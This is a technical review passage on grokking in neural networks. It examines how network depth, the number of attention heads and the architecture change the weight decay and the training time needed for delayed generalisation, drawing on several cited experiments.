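A wider network can generalise in fewer steps and still use more computation. In Kataria's networks, the computation per step grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples it. Even if the wider network needs 1.2 times fewer steps, it uses about 3.3 times as much computation before it generalises.

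## What happens as the model gets deeper

Experiments on depth at a fixed weight decay are all smaller than Song and Ye's width sweep. The most direct test on modular addition, by Manir and Rupa, has 15 runs. They report that networks with two hidden layers usually grok, networks with four never do, and networks with eight grok with the help of residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Their other runs suggest that the four-layer networks may fail because deeper networks without residual connections tolerate less weight decay before they stop learning at all.

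### Two, four and eight layers

All 15 networks trained on the same fifth of the addition table modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with learning rate η = 0.01 and weight decay λ = 0.002.

| Depth | Design | Width | Fitted the training set | Grokked | Delays (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain | 256 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 |
| 4 | Plain | 256 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
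| 8 | Residual connections, layer normalisation, gradient clipping | 512 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 |

Five runs per depth can establish very little. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both depths had the same chance of grokking. For depths 2 and 4, where 4 of 5 and 0 of 5 runs grokked, that probability is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more two-layer run had failed, it would have been 0.17. Comparing depth 4 with depth 8, where 3 of 5 runs grokked, also gives 0.17. Comparing depths 2 and 8 gives 1, which is no evidence of a difference. Manir and Rupa first ran three seeds at depth 8, all of which grokked, and then added two, neither of which did.

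The delays don't differ clearly between depths 2 and 8 either. The mean is 72,000 steps at depth 2 and about 33,000 at depth 8, but a single slow run causes most of that gap, and the medians are 29,000 and 28,000.

Every two-layer network fitted the training set by step 2,000 and no four-layer network ever did, which is the clearest difference in the table. If depth had no effect, the probability of this split would be about 0.008. The four-layer networks had not memorised the training set, so they could not have got stuck in a memorised solution, which is the explanation Manir and Rupa suggest. In a later experiment with the same settings, they conclude that the weight decay was too strong for the network to memorise.

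### Four layers can grok

Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks on the same task with several other settings:

| Width | η | λ | Activation function | Grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | GELU | 0 of 5 | – |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Tanh | 3 of 5 | 242,667 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | GELU | 0 of 3 | – |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.001 | GELU | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
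| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | GELU | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | ReLU | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | Tanh | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

Four layers do not by themselves prevent grokking. The wider four-layer GELU network grokked in every run at λ = 0.0005 and λ = 0.001, and in all five runs on multiplication. Some networks with ReLU or Tanh instead of GELU grokked even at the original width, learning rate and weight decay.

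The wider GELU network from the earlier decay sweep also failed at λ = 0.002 but grokked at half that value, which helps to identify the cause. Manir and Rupa stopped the failing runs after 60,000 steps, so some might have fitted the data later, but the networks with half the decay had generalised long before then.

The product ηλ doesn't explain the change. It is 0.00002 for the failing networks of width 256 and 0.000015 for the successful ones with λ = 0.0005, a difference of only a quarter. In this kind of training, each step is

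w ← w − η(g + λw)

where g is the gradient of the training loss. The weights stop moving when g = −λw, whatever the learning rate. So ηλ sets how fast decay acts, but λ alone sets how hard the training loss must pull to keep a weight from shrinking. That second quantity fell by a factor of four.

Depth therefore matters at a fixed weight decay in these experiments. With the same width, learning rate, activation function and λ = 0.002, a two-layer network could fit the training set but a four-layer network could not. The simplest check of this interpretation would be to train a four-layer network of width 256 with a smaller λ, which Manir and Rupa did not do.

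### How decay can stop a deep network from learning

*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) gives a possible reason. It studies networks that only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, trained with weight decay to predict a single number. If all the weights are zero, the network outputs zero for every input. With two matrices, training can get stuck at this setting only if decay is strong relative to the correlation between inputs and answers. With three or more, it is a local minimum however weak the decay, so a network whose weights are small enough drifts to zero even if a much better solution exists.

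A network with one weight per layer shows how this depends on depth. Suppose that all k weights equal w, so the output is w^k, and that the right output is 1. Training with decay minimises

½(1 − w^k)² + ½kλw²

and w grows only while

w^(k−2) · (1 − w^k) > λ

The left side comes from the training loss, which pulls on each weight through the product of all the others. If the weights are small, that product is tiny in a deep network. For k of at least 3, w has to start above roughly λ^(1/(k−2)), or decay wins. With λ = 0.002:

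| Weight matrices, k | Smallest starting weight that can grow |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any positive weight |
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

Manir and Rupa's two-layer network has four matrices, counting the input and output tables, and their four-layer network has six. In the toy model, going from four matrices to six raises the threshold almost fivefold. Real networks have many weights per layer, biases and a different loss, so the numbers don't carry over to them, but the threshold should still rise with depth.

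This account might also explain why GELU did worst at λ = 0.002. For inputs close to zero, GELU outputs about half its input, so four such layers shrink a weak signal 16-fold, while Tanh passes it on almost unchanged. Five runs per function are too few to confirm that ranking. If the explanation is right, the weights of the failed runs should be close to zero, but Manir and Rupa recorded weight norms only for networks that grokked.

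### Whether depth needs residual connections

Manir and Rupa conclude that residual connections and layer normalisation are necessary for grokking at greater depth, and sufficient to restore it. Each block of their eight-layer network computes

h ← h + 0.5 · F(LN(h))

where h is the vector passing through the network, LN is layer normalisation and F consists of two matrices with a GELU between them. If decay shrinks F to almost nothing, h still reaches the output, so the signal no longer has to survive a product of all the matrices. Layer normalisation also helps, because it gives F an input of normal size even when h is small. Both should make it easier to fit the training set under strong decay, and all five eight-layer networks did fit it.

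The experiment doesn't show which of the changes was responsible. Width alone probably wasn't, because the four-layer network also failed at width 512. Gradient clipping is also unlikely, because it shrinks large gradient steps but usually leaves weight decay unchanged, which should make fitting harder if anything. The more likely explanations are residual connections, normalisation or both, but Manir and Rupa don't report an eight-layer network without them.

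Residual connections don't fully protect a model from strong weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues increased the weight decay of ResNet18, an image classifier built around these connections, until it did no better than a model that ignores its input.

Deep networks can also generalise without residual connections. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained plain ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognise handwritten digits, using no residual connections. Each network had width 400 and was trained for 100,000 steps with weight decay λ = 0.01 and learning rate η = 0.001. With 5,000 training images, the deeper networks took longer to fit the training set and longer to generalise, and the delay was most pronounced with 12 layers. With 7,000 images, the four-layer network generalised without a delay. In the two deeper networks, test accuracy jumped twice, the second time after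 they had fitted the training set.

This seems to be good evidence that depth lengthens the delay at a fixed weight decay, but the size of the networks' starting outputs also increases with depth. Fan and colleagues multiplied the usual starting weights by eight to produce grokking on images, and that factor applies once per layer. With PyTorch's default weights, each ReLU layer shrinks the typical size of the signal by a factor of about 2.4. With weights eight times as large, each layer increases it about 3.3-fold, so going from 4 to 12 layers makes the starting outputs roughly 13,000 times as large. Larger outputs make training lazier and should delay generalisation on their own. A fairer comparison would choose the starting weights at each depth so that all the networks begin with outputs of the same size.

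Fan and colleagues also found that the weight norm was a poor guide to generalisation. In networks of the same depth trained on different numbers of images, the norm followed almost the same falling curve, although the networks generalised at different times and in different ways. The feature rank, which counts the independent directions in a layer's outputs, tracked these changes better and fell when test accuracy rose late. With 5,000 images, deeper networks had more final layers with a low rank: one of 4 layers, three of 8 and six of 12. Fan and colleagues suspect that the low rank causes the longer delays, but they did not test this by changing the rank directly.

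Weaker decay did not always mean a longer delay in these experiments either. With 5,000 images, a network with λ = 0.005 generalised without a delay, while one with λ = 0.01 grokked, which is the opposite of what the delay law predicts. With 2,000 images, the weaker decay was not enough for the network to generalise at all.

### Transformers with equal parameter counts

If the speeds of memorising and generalising depend only on the number of parameters, a deep, narrow transformer should start to grok at the same parameter count as a shallow, wide one. Song and Ye tried to test this by training one-head transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on division modulo five primes, with four seeds per model and λ = 1. For the deeper models, they chose widths to give seven approximate parameter counts between 5,000 and 500,000.

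Extending their parameter formula to L layers gives

P = 16Ld² + (2p + 2L + 5)d

At p = 97, a 500,000-parameter model has a width of about 122 with two layers and about 55 with ten. A 5,000-parameter model has a width of about 10 with two layers and about 5 with ten.

Song and Ye planned to compare the predicted and observed onset of grokking in 25 combinations of prime and depth, but could do so in only two, one with two layers and one with six. They could not locate the onset in the other 23, and in 16 of those they also found no point where the memorisation and generalisation times crossed.

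The onset was hard to locate partly because Song and Ye count a model as the onset only if every smaller model has at least one run known to have no delay. If all runs of a small model time out before reaching either accuracy threshold, their delays are unknown, so the onset is too, even if every larger model clearly groks. Such timeouts were likely, because Song and Ye estimate that three or four of the seven parameter counts, depending on the prime, are too low to store the training answers.

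The number of seeds matters as well. In two-layer models, Song and Ye located the onset for all ten of their original primes using ten seeds, but could score only one of five primes using four. With only four seeds, the run that would settle the question for a small model may be missing.

Grokking began at 27% fewer parameters than predicted in the two-layer models and 43% fewer in the six-layer models, the only two usable cases. One deeper model family at one prime cannot show whether depth changes the prediction. Song and Ye call the depth results inconclusive. A better experiment would skip the smallest models and use the saved computing time to test more seeds and more widths near the expected crossing.

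In a small image-generation comparison, adding a second layer improved final accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, to draw the letter that stands for the sum of two others modulo 23. With 256 different pictures of each letter, a one-layer model with an extra feed-forward part levelled off at about 94% accuracy, while a standard two-layer model was nearly perfect. Both models grokked, so depth did not determine whether generalisation came late. The second layer also adds parameters, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the two-layer model with a wider one-layer model.

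### An inverted U on language tasks

Experiments on language show a clearer pattern with transformer depth. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds per depth. In one task, the model had to turn statements into questions. The question form of "the dog that can swim has barked" starts with "has", the verb of the main clause, and not with "can", the first verb in the sentence. The training sentences fit both the main-verb rule and the first-verb rule, so only sentences of a new kind show which rule the model has learned. In the other task, the model had to change a sentence's tense and make the verb agree with its subject.

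The models did well on familiar kinds of sentences early on, and many got the new kinds right only much later. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy on the new kinds of sentences eventually passed 80%. On both tasks, most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did.

Models of every depth reached about the same training loss on the question task, so those that failed to generalise had still fit the training data, unlike Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks. Weight norm did not predict success. Norms kept growing at every depth, including in the runs that generalised, and the shallow models that failed had the largest norms per layer. A better predictor was how closely a model's internal computation matched one that builds a sentence phrase by phrase, as in a grammatical tree.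 This match was closest at the most successful depth.

It is unclear how much weight decay contributed to these results. Murty and colleagues used AdamW and list its other settings, but not the weight decay coefficient λ. If they kept PyTorch's default of 0.01, the time constant 1/(ηλ) at their best learning rate of 0.0001 was a million steps. Over a run of 300,000 steps, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about 26%. Decay that weak would be consistent with the growing norms.

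The parameter count also rose with depth. All the models had a width of 512, so by the rule P ≈ 12Ld² each layer added about 3.1 million parameters, and the total rose from 6.3 million to 31.5 million. The inverted U could therefore be an effect of size. A few runs with narrower ten-layer models would help separate the two effects.

Later work on the same tasks weakens the comparison with modular arithmetic. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes structural grokking from classic grokking, in which a model goes from memorising examples to handling unseen examples of the same sort. In structural grokking, the model can already do this and switches from one general rule to another. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) points out that a model can do well on the tense task without the intended rule, because the verb in that dataset always agrees with the first noun. The question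 task is therefore better evidence for the inverted U, but it still measures which rule a model prefers, not how long it takes to stop memorising.

### How depth changes what weight decay favours

Depth can also change which kind of solution training finds, even when it doesn't expand what the network can represent. Notsawo and colleagues show this with sparse recovery, the task of finding a vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. In their basic example, the vector has 100 entries, five of them non-zero, and there are 30 measurements. Infinitely many vectors fit the measurements exactly, so fitting the data is easy, but finding the right vector requires a preference for sparse ones.

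A network with one layer learns the vector a directly. As the earlier discussion of other regularisers described, it recovers the right answer with a penalty on the entries' absolute values but not with weight decay. A deeper version writes each entry as a product of L weights:

aᵢ = A₁ᵢ · A₂ᵢ · … · A_Lᵢ

This version can represent the same vectors as before, but gradient descent moves through them differently. Suppose that the L weights behind a positive entry are all equal to u, so that aᵢ = u^L. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the others, u^(L−1). A small change in u also changes aᵢ by a factor of L·u^(L−1). Together, these give

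change in aᵢ ≈ −η · L · aᵢ^(2−2/L) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to aᵢ. With L = 1, entries with equal gradients move at equal speed. With L = 2, the speed is proportional to the size of the entry, and with more layers small entries move more slowly still. If all the entries start close to zero, the few that matter most break away and grow, and they fit the data before the others have moved much. The result is a sparse vector without any explicit penalty.

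In experiments with small starting weights, depth replaced the sparsity penalty. Deeper networks recovered the vector from fewer measurements and with less error. The delay between fitting and generalising became shorter even though training as a whole took longer, which is possible because a network that starts slowly also fits its training data later. Training error fell in steps, as one would expect if the important entries emerge one after another.

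With large starting weights, the network can fit the data before it has become sparse, and weight decay then has work to do. Its effect depends on depth too. Decay penalises the squares of the weights, and the smallest sum of squares that L weights can have when their product is aᵢ is

L · |aᵢ|^(2/L)

For L = 1, the penalty is the ordinary square. For L = 2, it is twice the absolute value, which is the penalty the one-layer network needed to recover the vector. The difference shows in a comparison between a vector whose only non-zero entry is 1 and a vector with four entries of 0.5, which have the same Euclidean norm.

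| Layers, L | Speed of an entry of 0.01 relative to an entry of 1 | Penalty on one entry of 1 | Penalty on four entries of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/464 | 3 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1/1,000 | 4 | 11.3 |

Weight decay favours neither vector when the network has one layer, but with two or more it favours the sparse one, increasingly so with depth. Notsawo and colleagues found that networks with more than two layers, large starting weights and a small weight decay grokked, first fitting the data and later recovering the correct vector. In a similar set-up with one layer, the error dropped late but the network never recovered the correct vector.

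Depth can therefore turn a network that never generalises into one that groks, or into one that generalises with little delay, depending on the starting weights. In ordinary linear networks, where each layer multiplies by a full matrix, the same argument applies to the singular values of the combined matrix, so depth favours low rank instead of sparsity. Whether either preference helps depends on the task. The rule for modular addition is sparse in the sense that it uses a few frequencies, but these formulas don't directly describe that kind of sparsity.

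Two linear networks of different depth with the same weight decay λ have different penalties on the function they compute. Changing the depth at a fixed λ therefore also changes the regularisation, which is a more basic problem for these comparisons than the choice of λ or η.

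## What happens as the number of attention heads changes

Changing the number of heads should be the cleanest test of how a transformer's shape affects grokking, because at a fixed width it leaves the parameter count almost unchanged. But no published experiment appears to vary only the number of heads and report how often, or how soon, the models grok. Verma varied the number of heads, but he reports how the heads differed from one another, not how quickly the models generalised. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that reset some of the heads, replaced learned attention with a fixed pattern, or trained part of the attention layer without weight decay.

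### What more heads change

In each head, token i has a query vector qᵢ and token j has a key vector kⱼ, both with d/H numbers. Their score is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √(d/H)

and the softmax function turns these scores into the shares that token i draws from each token, which add up to 1.

A table of one head's scores for all pairs of tokens is the product of two matrices, one with d/H columns and one with d/H rows. Its rank, the number of independent patterns it can combine, is therefore at most d/H. At width 128:

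| Heads | Head size, and highest rank of its scores | Parameters per head | Attention parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| 8 | 16 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 2 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

The rank limit may matter little in modular addition. A single sum has three tokens (a, b and the equals sign), so its score table is three by three and the limit affects only heads of size one or two. In a one-layer model, the answer depends on the information that attention moves from a and b to the equals sign. The equals sign has the same query for every sum, so even a head of size one could compute the necessary scores. In deeper models, the query can depend on a and b, and larger heads could be useful. Verma proves the limit but does not identify the rank that the task requires.

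The trained network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also suggests that small heads could be enough. It had four heads, and the share that each drew from a followed a simple formula:

share ≈ 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and each head had its own α, β and frequency k. The formula explained 98–99% of the variation in each head. One head used k = 35, one used 52 and two used 42. A single frequency needs only a cosine and a sine, so a head of size two could in principle represent it.

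Head size also affects how fast attention can change. Adam's first steps move every weight by about the same amount. If all d/H products in a score move in the same direction, the score changes in proportion to √(d/H), so it can change four times as fast in a head of size 32 as in one of size 2. The number of heads could therefore affect the timing of grokking through both the rank of the scores and the speed of learning, even when parameter counts are equal.

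### How heads of different sizes behave

Verma used two measures of how heads differ:

- **Head similarity** is the average cosine similarity between the attention shares of two heads in the same layer. It is 1 if all heads have identical patterns.
- **Entropy spread** is the standard deviation, across the heads in a layer, of the entropy of their attention. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the shares. With three tokens, it is 0 if a head draws everything from one token and about 1.10 if it draws equally from all three.

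Entropy spread and head similarity are both averaged over layers, but they can disagree, as the two heads with k = 42 in the earlier example show. For the sum 0 + 76, the formula puts about 81% of one head's attention on the 0 and about 20% of the other's. The two heads attend in nearly opposite ways, but their entropies are almost equal, so the difference would show up in head similarity and not in entropy spread.

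In his usual model, with eight heads and λ = 1, the similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking. It later fell to 0.88 while test accuracy stayed high. So the heads became more alike at first, and specialised only after the model had generalised.

The head sweep consisted of 44 runs with the width fixed. The maximum entropy spread reached in a run increased with head size up to 16, with no clear difference between sizes 16 and 32. At width 128, head sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 correspond to 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 heads.

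The levelling off is less certain than the rise. In an appendix, Verma fits another formula to runs on four arithmetic operations:

highest spread ∝ (d/H) / (λ + √(d/H))

This curve has no upper limit. At λ = 1, it predicts a spread 50% larger for heads of size 32 than for heads of size 16. It fits those runs much better than the curve that levels off, but the runs include only two head sizes, 16 and 64, and the models with larger heads were also wider and deeper.

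With heads of size two, the spread was close to that of models trained on random labels, which averaged 0.087, though the difference was detectable (p = 0.009). Models trained on random labels have no rule to learn, so the similarity may mean that fewer of the models with tiny heads grokked. They may also have grokked normally while their heads stayed alike. Verma's published results don't show which explanation is right, but his released run records have a field for the epoch at which each run grokked, so it may be possible to find out without training new models.

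Models with very many heads can learn arithmetic. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer with 160 heads trained to add four numbers modulo 31, and reports grokking for sums of two to five numbers. But results from a single head count can't show whether a model with fewer heads would have learned faster.

The second formula also gives a rough estimate of when strong decay makes the heads identical. At λ = √(d/H), the spread is half what it would be without decay. That is λ = 4 for heads of size 16 but only 1.4 for heads of size 2, so a model with many small heads might collapse at a weaker decay. The estimate fails for Verma's largest model. Its 12 heads had size 64, which puts the halfway point at λ = 8, but it collapsed at λ = 1, probably because of something other than head size.

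### Resetting two of the eight heads

Verma also tested whether a model depends on the particular patterns its heads have learned. He gave two of the eight heads new random weights at the point where the entropy spread peaked, usually after 1,000 to 2,000 iterations. He did this with ten seeds at each of two weight decays, 0.015 and 0.05, and compared each run with an undisturbed run from the same seed.

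All 20 runs with reset heads grokked, as did all 20 undisturbed runs. With 20 successes out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The average shift in grokking time was 377 iterations, with a standard deviation of 1,282. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −220 to +980 iterations, so a delay of several hundred iterations is still possible. If some runs had already grokked before the reset, the reset couldn't have changed their timing.

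The reset reduced the later differences between heads. The highest entropy spread fell by 0.038 on average and by 0.055 at λ = 0.05. The smaller fall at λ = 0.015 was not statistically significant. In a third group of runs, Verma reduced the weight norm instead of resetting heads, and the spread did not change significantly. This suggests that losing the attention patterns caused the fall in the reset runs. The experiment also suggests that a model can generalise with heads that are less specialised, although the model still had eight heads and the reset ones could learn new patterns.

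### Replacing learned attention with a plain average

The number of heads may not matter much if a model doesn't need learned attention patterns. The plain networks described earlier grok without attention, and so can other networks. Verma trained an LSTM and a Mamba network, which both process tokens in sequence. At λ = 0.07, all ten runs of each grokked, although the weakest decay that worked differed between the two.

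In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Alper Yıldırım removed only the learned part of attention. He set all the scores to zero, so that every token drew exactly one third from each of the three tokens. The heads then differ only in what they extract from that average. Their combined output is

W_O W_V x̄

where x̄ is the average of the token vectors entering the layer, and W_V and W_O are the d × d matrices that produce the values and recombine the heads' outputs. The number of heads does not appear in this formula. Four heads of size 32 can compute exactly the same functions as 64 heads of size two.

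Yıldırım trained one-layer models of width 128 on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. With layer normalisation and weight decay λ = 1, all ten runs reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 epochs. He reports that training and test accuracy rose together, and shows this for one seed. A second version, with token vectors of fixed length, also reached 100% in all ten runs without weight decay, but in only six of ten with λ = 1.

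Only the version with fixed-length vectors avoided grokking without weight decay, though Verma describes this work without that limit. That version also generalised without decay when its attention was learned, so the experiment doesn't show that uniform attention makes decay unnecessary in an ordinary transformer.

The speed-up is also hard to measure from these runs. With learned attention and a learning rate of 0.0006, the model with layer normalisation already generalised after 7,800 epochs on average, so success within 20,000 epochs does not by itself show an improvement. Yıldırım also changed Adam's β₂, which sets how far back its average of squared gradients reaches, from 0.999 to 0.98.

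Hampton and colleagues provide a better comparison. Only two of ten runs of their unmodified transformer generalised at λ = 1. With uniform attention, all ten did, after an average of 4,880 epochs. This is a tenth of the unmodified transformer's average of 48,820, which counts each run that did not generalise as 50,000 epochs, the full training budget. In their version with fixed-length vectors and no weight decay, which already generalised quickly, uniform attention made almost no difference (680 epochs instead of 720).

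The form of attention can matter a great deal at a fixed weight decay, even when the model doesn't need learned attention patterns. The most likely reason is that addition depends equally on both numbers, and a model with learned attention can spend a long time relying too heavily on one of them. This would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that changes that concentrated attention slowed generalisation.

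Uniform attention did not help in the same way with permutations, where order matters. On a table of 120 permutations, Yıldırım's uniform-attention models with ordinary normalisation reached about 99% test accuracy, but no sooner than models with learned attention. This is surprising if, as he argues, averaging discards information about order. Only 840 of the 14,400 pairs give the same result in both orders, so a model without that information could answer at most 53% of the table correctly. Some of it must have reached the output, perhaps because the model normalises each token's vector together with its position before averaging.

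These results suggest two possible outcomes for the missing head sweep. If uneven attention slows the learning of addition, models with many small heads might grok sooner than models with a few large ones, because the small heads' scores change more slowly. If the solution needs high-rank scores, models with small heads should instead grok later or not at all. Repeating the sweep with uniform attention would be a useful control, since any remaining effect of head count could not come from attention patterns.

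### Query and key matrices without weight decay

Weight decay could also affect grokking by shrinking the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, tested a transformer in which decay could not shrink them. He kept the columns of each head's query and key matrices at length one and at right angles to each other (the set of such matrices is called a Stiefel manifold). Decay would shrink every column by the same fraction, which the constraint doesn't allow, so it has no effect on these matrices, though it still acts on the rest of the network.

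The models had two layers, width 128 and four heads. Guerrero trained them on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 for 20,000 epochs with λ = 1, using five seeds per setting:

| Adam settings | Query and key matrices | Grokked | Median epoch | Mean test accuracy, last 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₂ = 0.999 | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 4,985 | 78% |
| β₂ = 0.999 | Constrained | 4 of 5 | 8,785 | 57% |
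| β₂ = 0.98, short warm-up | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 2,230 | 95% |
| β₂ = 0.98, short warm-up | Constrained | 2 of 5 | 8,840 | 82% |

The difference in late test accuracy was significant with the second Adam settings (p = 0.019) but not with the first (p = 0.18). Changing the Adam settings more than halved the median time for ordinary models, so Yıldırım's change of β₂ may explain part of the speed he observed with uniform attention.

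Guerrero concludes that weight shrinkage matters for grokking in the token vectors, the feed-forward layers and the output, but not in the queries and keys. The successful constrained runs show that a model can generalise without decay acting on its queries and keys. The constrained models were less reliable, but the missing decay may not be the reason, because they also had different starting weights and a different optimiser for the query and key matrices.

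He also tried removing decay from the queries and keys without constraining them, which is a more direct test. That model first passed 95% test accuracy at epoch 2,500 but ended at 0.9%. This was a single run, and accuracy in this set-up repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Two runs of the ordinary model with the same seed and settings ended at 61% and 97%. When he froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values, one of two runs still grokked. All of these models had four heads of size 32, and the result could be different with heads of size two, where each head has far fewer random directions.

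## Whether the weight decay needed for grokking depends on the model

The critical weight decay λc, at which half of the runs grok within the training budget, seems to depend on the model. Verma estimated λc for two sizes of transformer and three other kinds of network. His highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest, although differences in the tasks may account for part of that range.

### Five models at one learning rate

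All five models used AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512, and had 10,000 epochs to learn arithmetic modulo 97. Each model trained at seven values of λ, up to 0.07. The two transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with five seeds per setting. The Mamba network, the LSTM and a plain network with four layers of 512 units trained only on addition, with ten seeds per setting.

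For each model, Verma fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of runs that grokked:

share = 1 / (1 + (λc/λ)^k)

Here k sets how steep the curve is. For the LSTM, k = 6.7 and λc = 0.0365, so the curve gives 21% at λ = 0.03 and 89% at λ = 0.05. The observed counts were two out of ten and nine out of ten.

| Model | Parameters | Runs that grokked | λc | 95% interval | Budget in time constants at λc |
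|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.82 million | 102 of 140 | 0.0077 | 0.0056–0.0106 | 0.8 |
| Medium transformer | 19 million | 82 of 140 | 0.0128 | 0.0076–0.0194 | 1.3 |
| Mamba | 0.96 million | 46 of 70 | 0.0144 | 0.0106–0.0159 | 1.4 |
| LSTM | 7.68 million | 22 of 70 | 0.0365 | 0.0299–0.0473 | 3.7 |
| Plain network | About 1 million, judging by its shape | 13 of 70 | 0.0511 | 0.0495–0.0591 | 5.1 |

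The last column compares the budget with the time constant 1/(ηλ). An epoch has about ten steps, so each run lasted about 100,000 steps. At λc, decay alone would shrink the small transformer's weights by about half over that time, and the plain network's by more than 99%.

The three networks that learned only addition give the fairest comparison, because they had the same task, decay values, number of seeds and budget. The table shows how many of ten runs grokked:

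| λ | Mamba | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 and below | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At λ = 0.02, every Mamba run grokked, but only one LSTM run and no plain-network run did. If Mamba and the LSTM had the same chance of grokking, a split this uneven between them would have a probability of about 0.0001. This is direct evidence against the claim that the same weight decay gives the same result in any architecture.

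At λ = 0.07, however, all five models grokked in every run. An experimenter who used only that value would have found no difference in success rate between the architectures. Architecture matters most when the decay is only just strong enough for some of the models.

The models have very different parameter counts, but size doesn't explain the order of their thresholds. The Mamba network and the plain network both have about a million parameters, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of 3.5. Verma also trained a smaller Mamba network, with 0.49 million parameters. Its λc was 0.0163, with an interval that overlaps the larger Mamba network's.

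The task seems to matter. The larger Mamba network had a λc of 0.0191 on multiplication, compared with 0.0144 on addition, and the intervals don't overlap. For the medium transformer, separate estimates for the four operations ranged from 0.003 to 0.025, but each is based on only 35 runs and their intervals overlap. The gap between the transformers and the Mamba network could therefore come from the mix of tasks.

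We can also infer little about the effect of size from the two transformers. The medium one has a threshold 1.7 times as high, which would fit the earlier calculation that the same λ is relatively weaker in a wider matrix. But the intervals overlap, so the true values could be equal, and the medium model also differs in depth, with six layers instead of four. Verma concludes that his results don't support a steady rise of λc with size.

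These thresholds were also all measured at one learning rate. Since the shrinkage depends on ηλ, λc should be lower at a higher learning rate, though not necessarily by the same factor in each architecture. If the plain network trains best at a higher learning rate than the Mamba network, tuning η separately for each could narrow the gap between their thresholds or reverse it.

### Two estimates for the same small transformer

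In Verma's main sweep, the small transformer's λc was 0.0158, about twice the 0.0077 in the table, and the two intervals don't overlap. He attributes the difference to procedure. The main sweep covered only addition and used 13 values of λ, while the second sweep pooled four operations, used seven values and stopped at 10,000 epochs.

Pooling the operations doesn't seem to explain the difference. Addition had the highest success rate in the second sweep, at 73%, and subtraction had the lowest, at 49%. A sweep of addition alone should therefore give a lower threshold than a sweep of all four operations, but Verma's estimate is higher.

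The training budget may not explain the difference either. Verma's formula for the threshold in the main sweep assumes 20,000 epochs, and a longer budget should also lower λc. A main sweep of only about 5,000 epochs could account for almost all of the difference. The spacing of the λ values may have contributed, but the cause remains unclear.

Two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two, so I would treat smaller differences between models as weak evidence. The LSTM and the plain network differ from the transformer by more than that, with thresholds 2.3 and 3.2 times the higher transformer estimate. The Mamba network's threshold is less than twice that estimate, so it may need no more decay than the transformer.

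### How the threshold depends on the training budget

The delay law implies that λc is inversely proportional to the training budget, T. In Verma's main sweep, runs at λ = 0.1 took 1,090 epochs on average. By this rule, a run would take 10,000 epochs at λ = 0.011 and 20,000 at λ = 0.0055. The same model at λ = 0.008 would therefore fail with a budget of 10,000 epochs and succeed with 20,000.

The differences between architectures could then be differences in how soon they generalise at the same weight decay. If the plain network's threshold also falls as 1/T, it would reach the Mamba network's 0.0144 after about 35,000 epochs. The experiment shows only that none of the ten plain-network runs grokked at λ = 0.02 within 10,000 epochs, so a plain network might still grok at that decay with longer training.

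A higher learning rate should act much like training for longer. Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold in one architecture at λ = 3. The time to generalise changed sevenfold, but the weight norm when the model generalised stayed the same to within about 1%. They don't expect that norm to carry over to other architectures, so it can't be used to predict λc for a new model.

Verma's formula gave a threshold of 0.0124 for the main sweep. He interprets its constant, c = 18.6, as the factor by which AdamW speeds up the shrinking of the weights. But he measures time in epochs, so a factor of about ten of this probably comes from the number of steps per epoch, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 per step.

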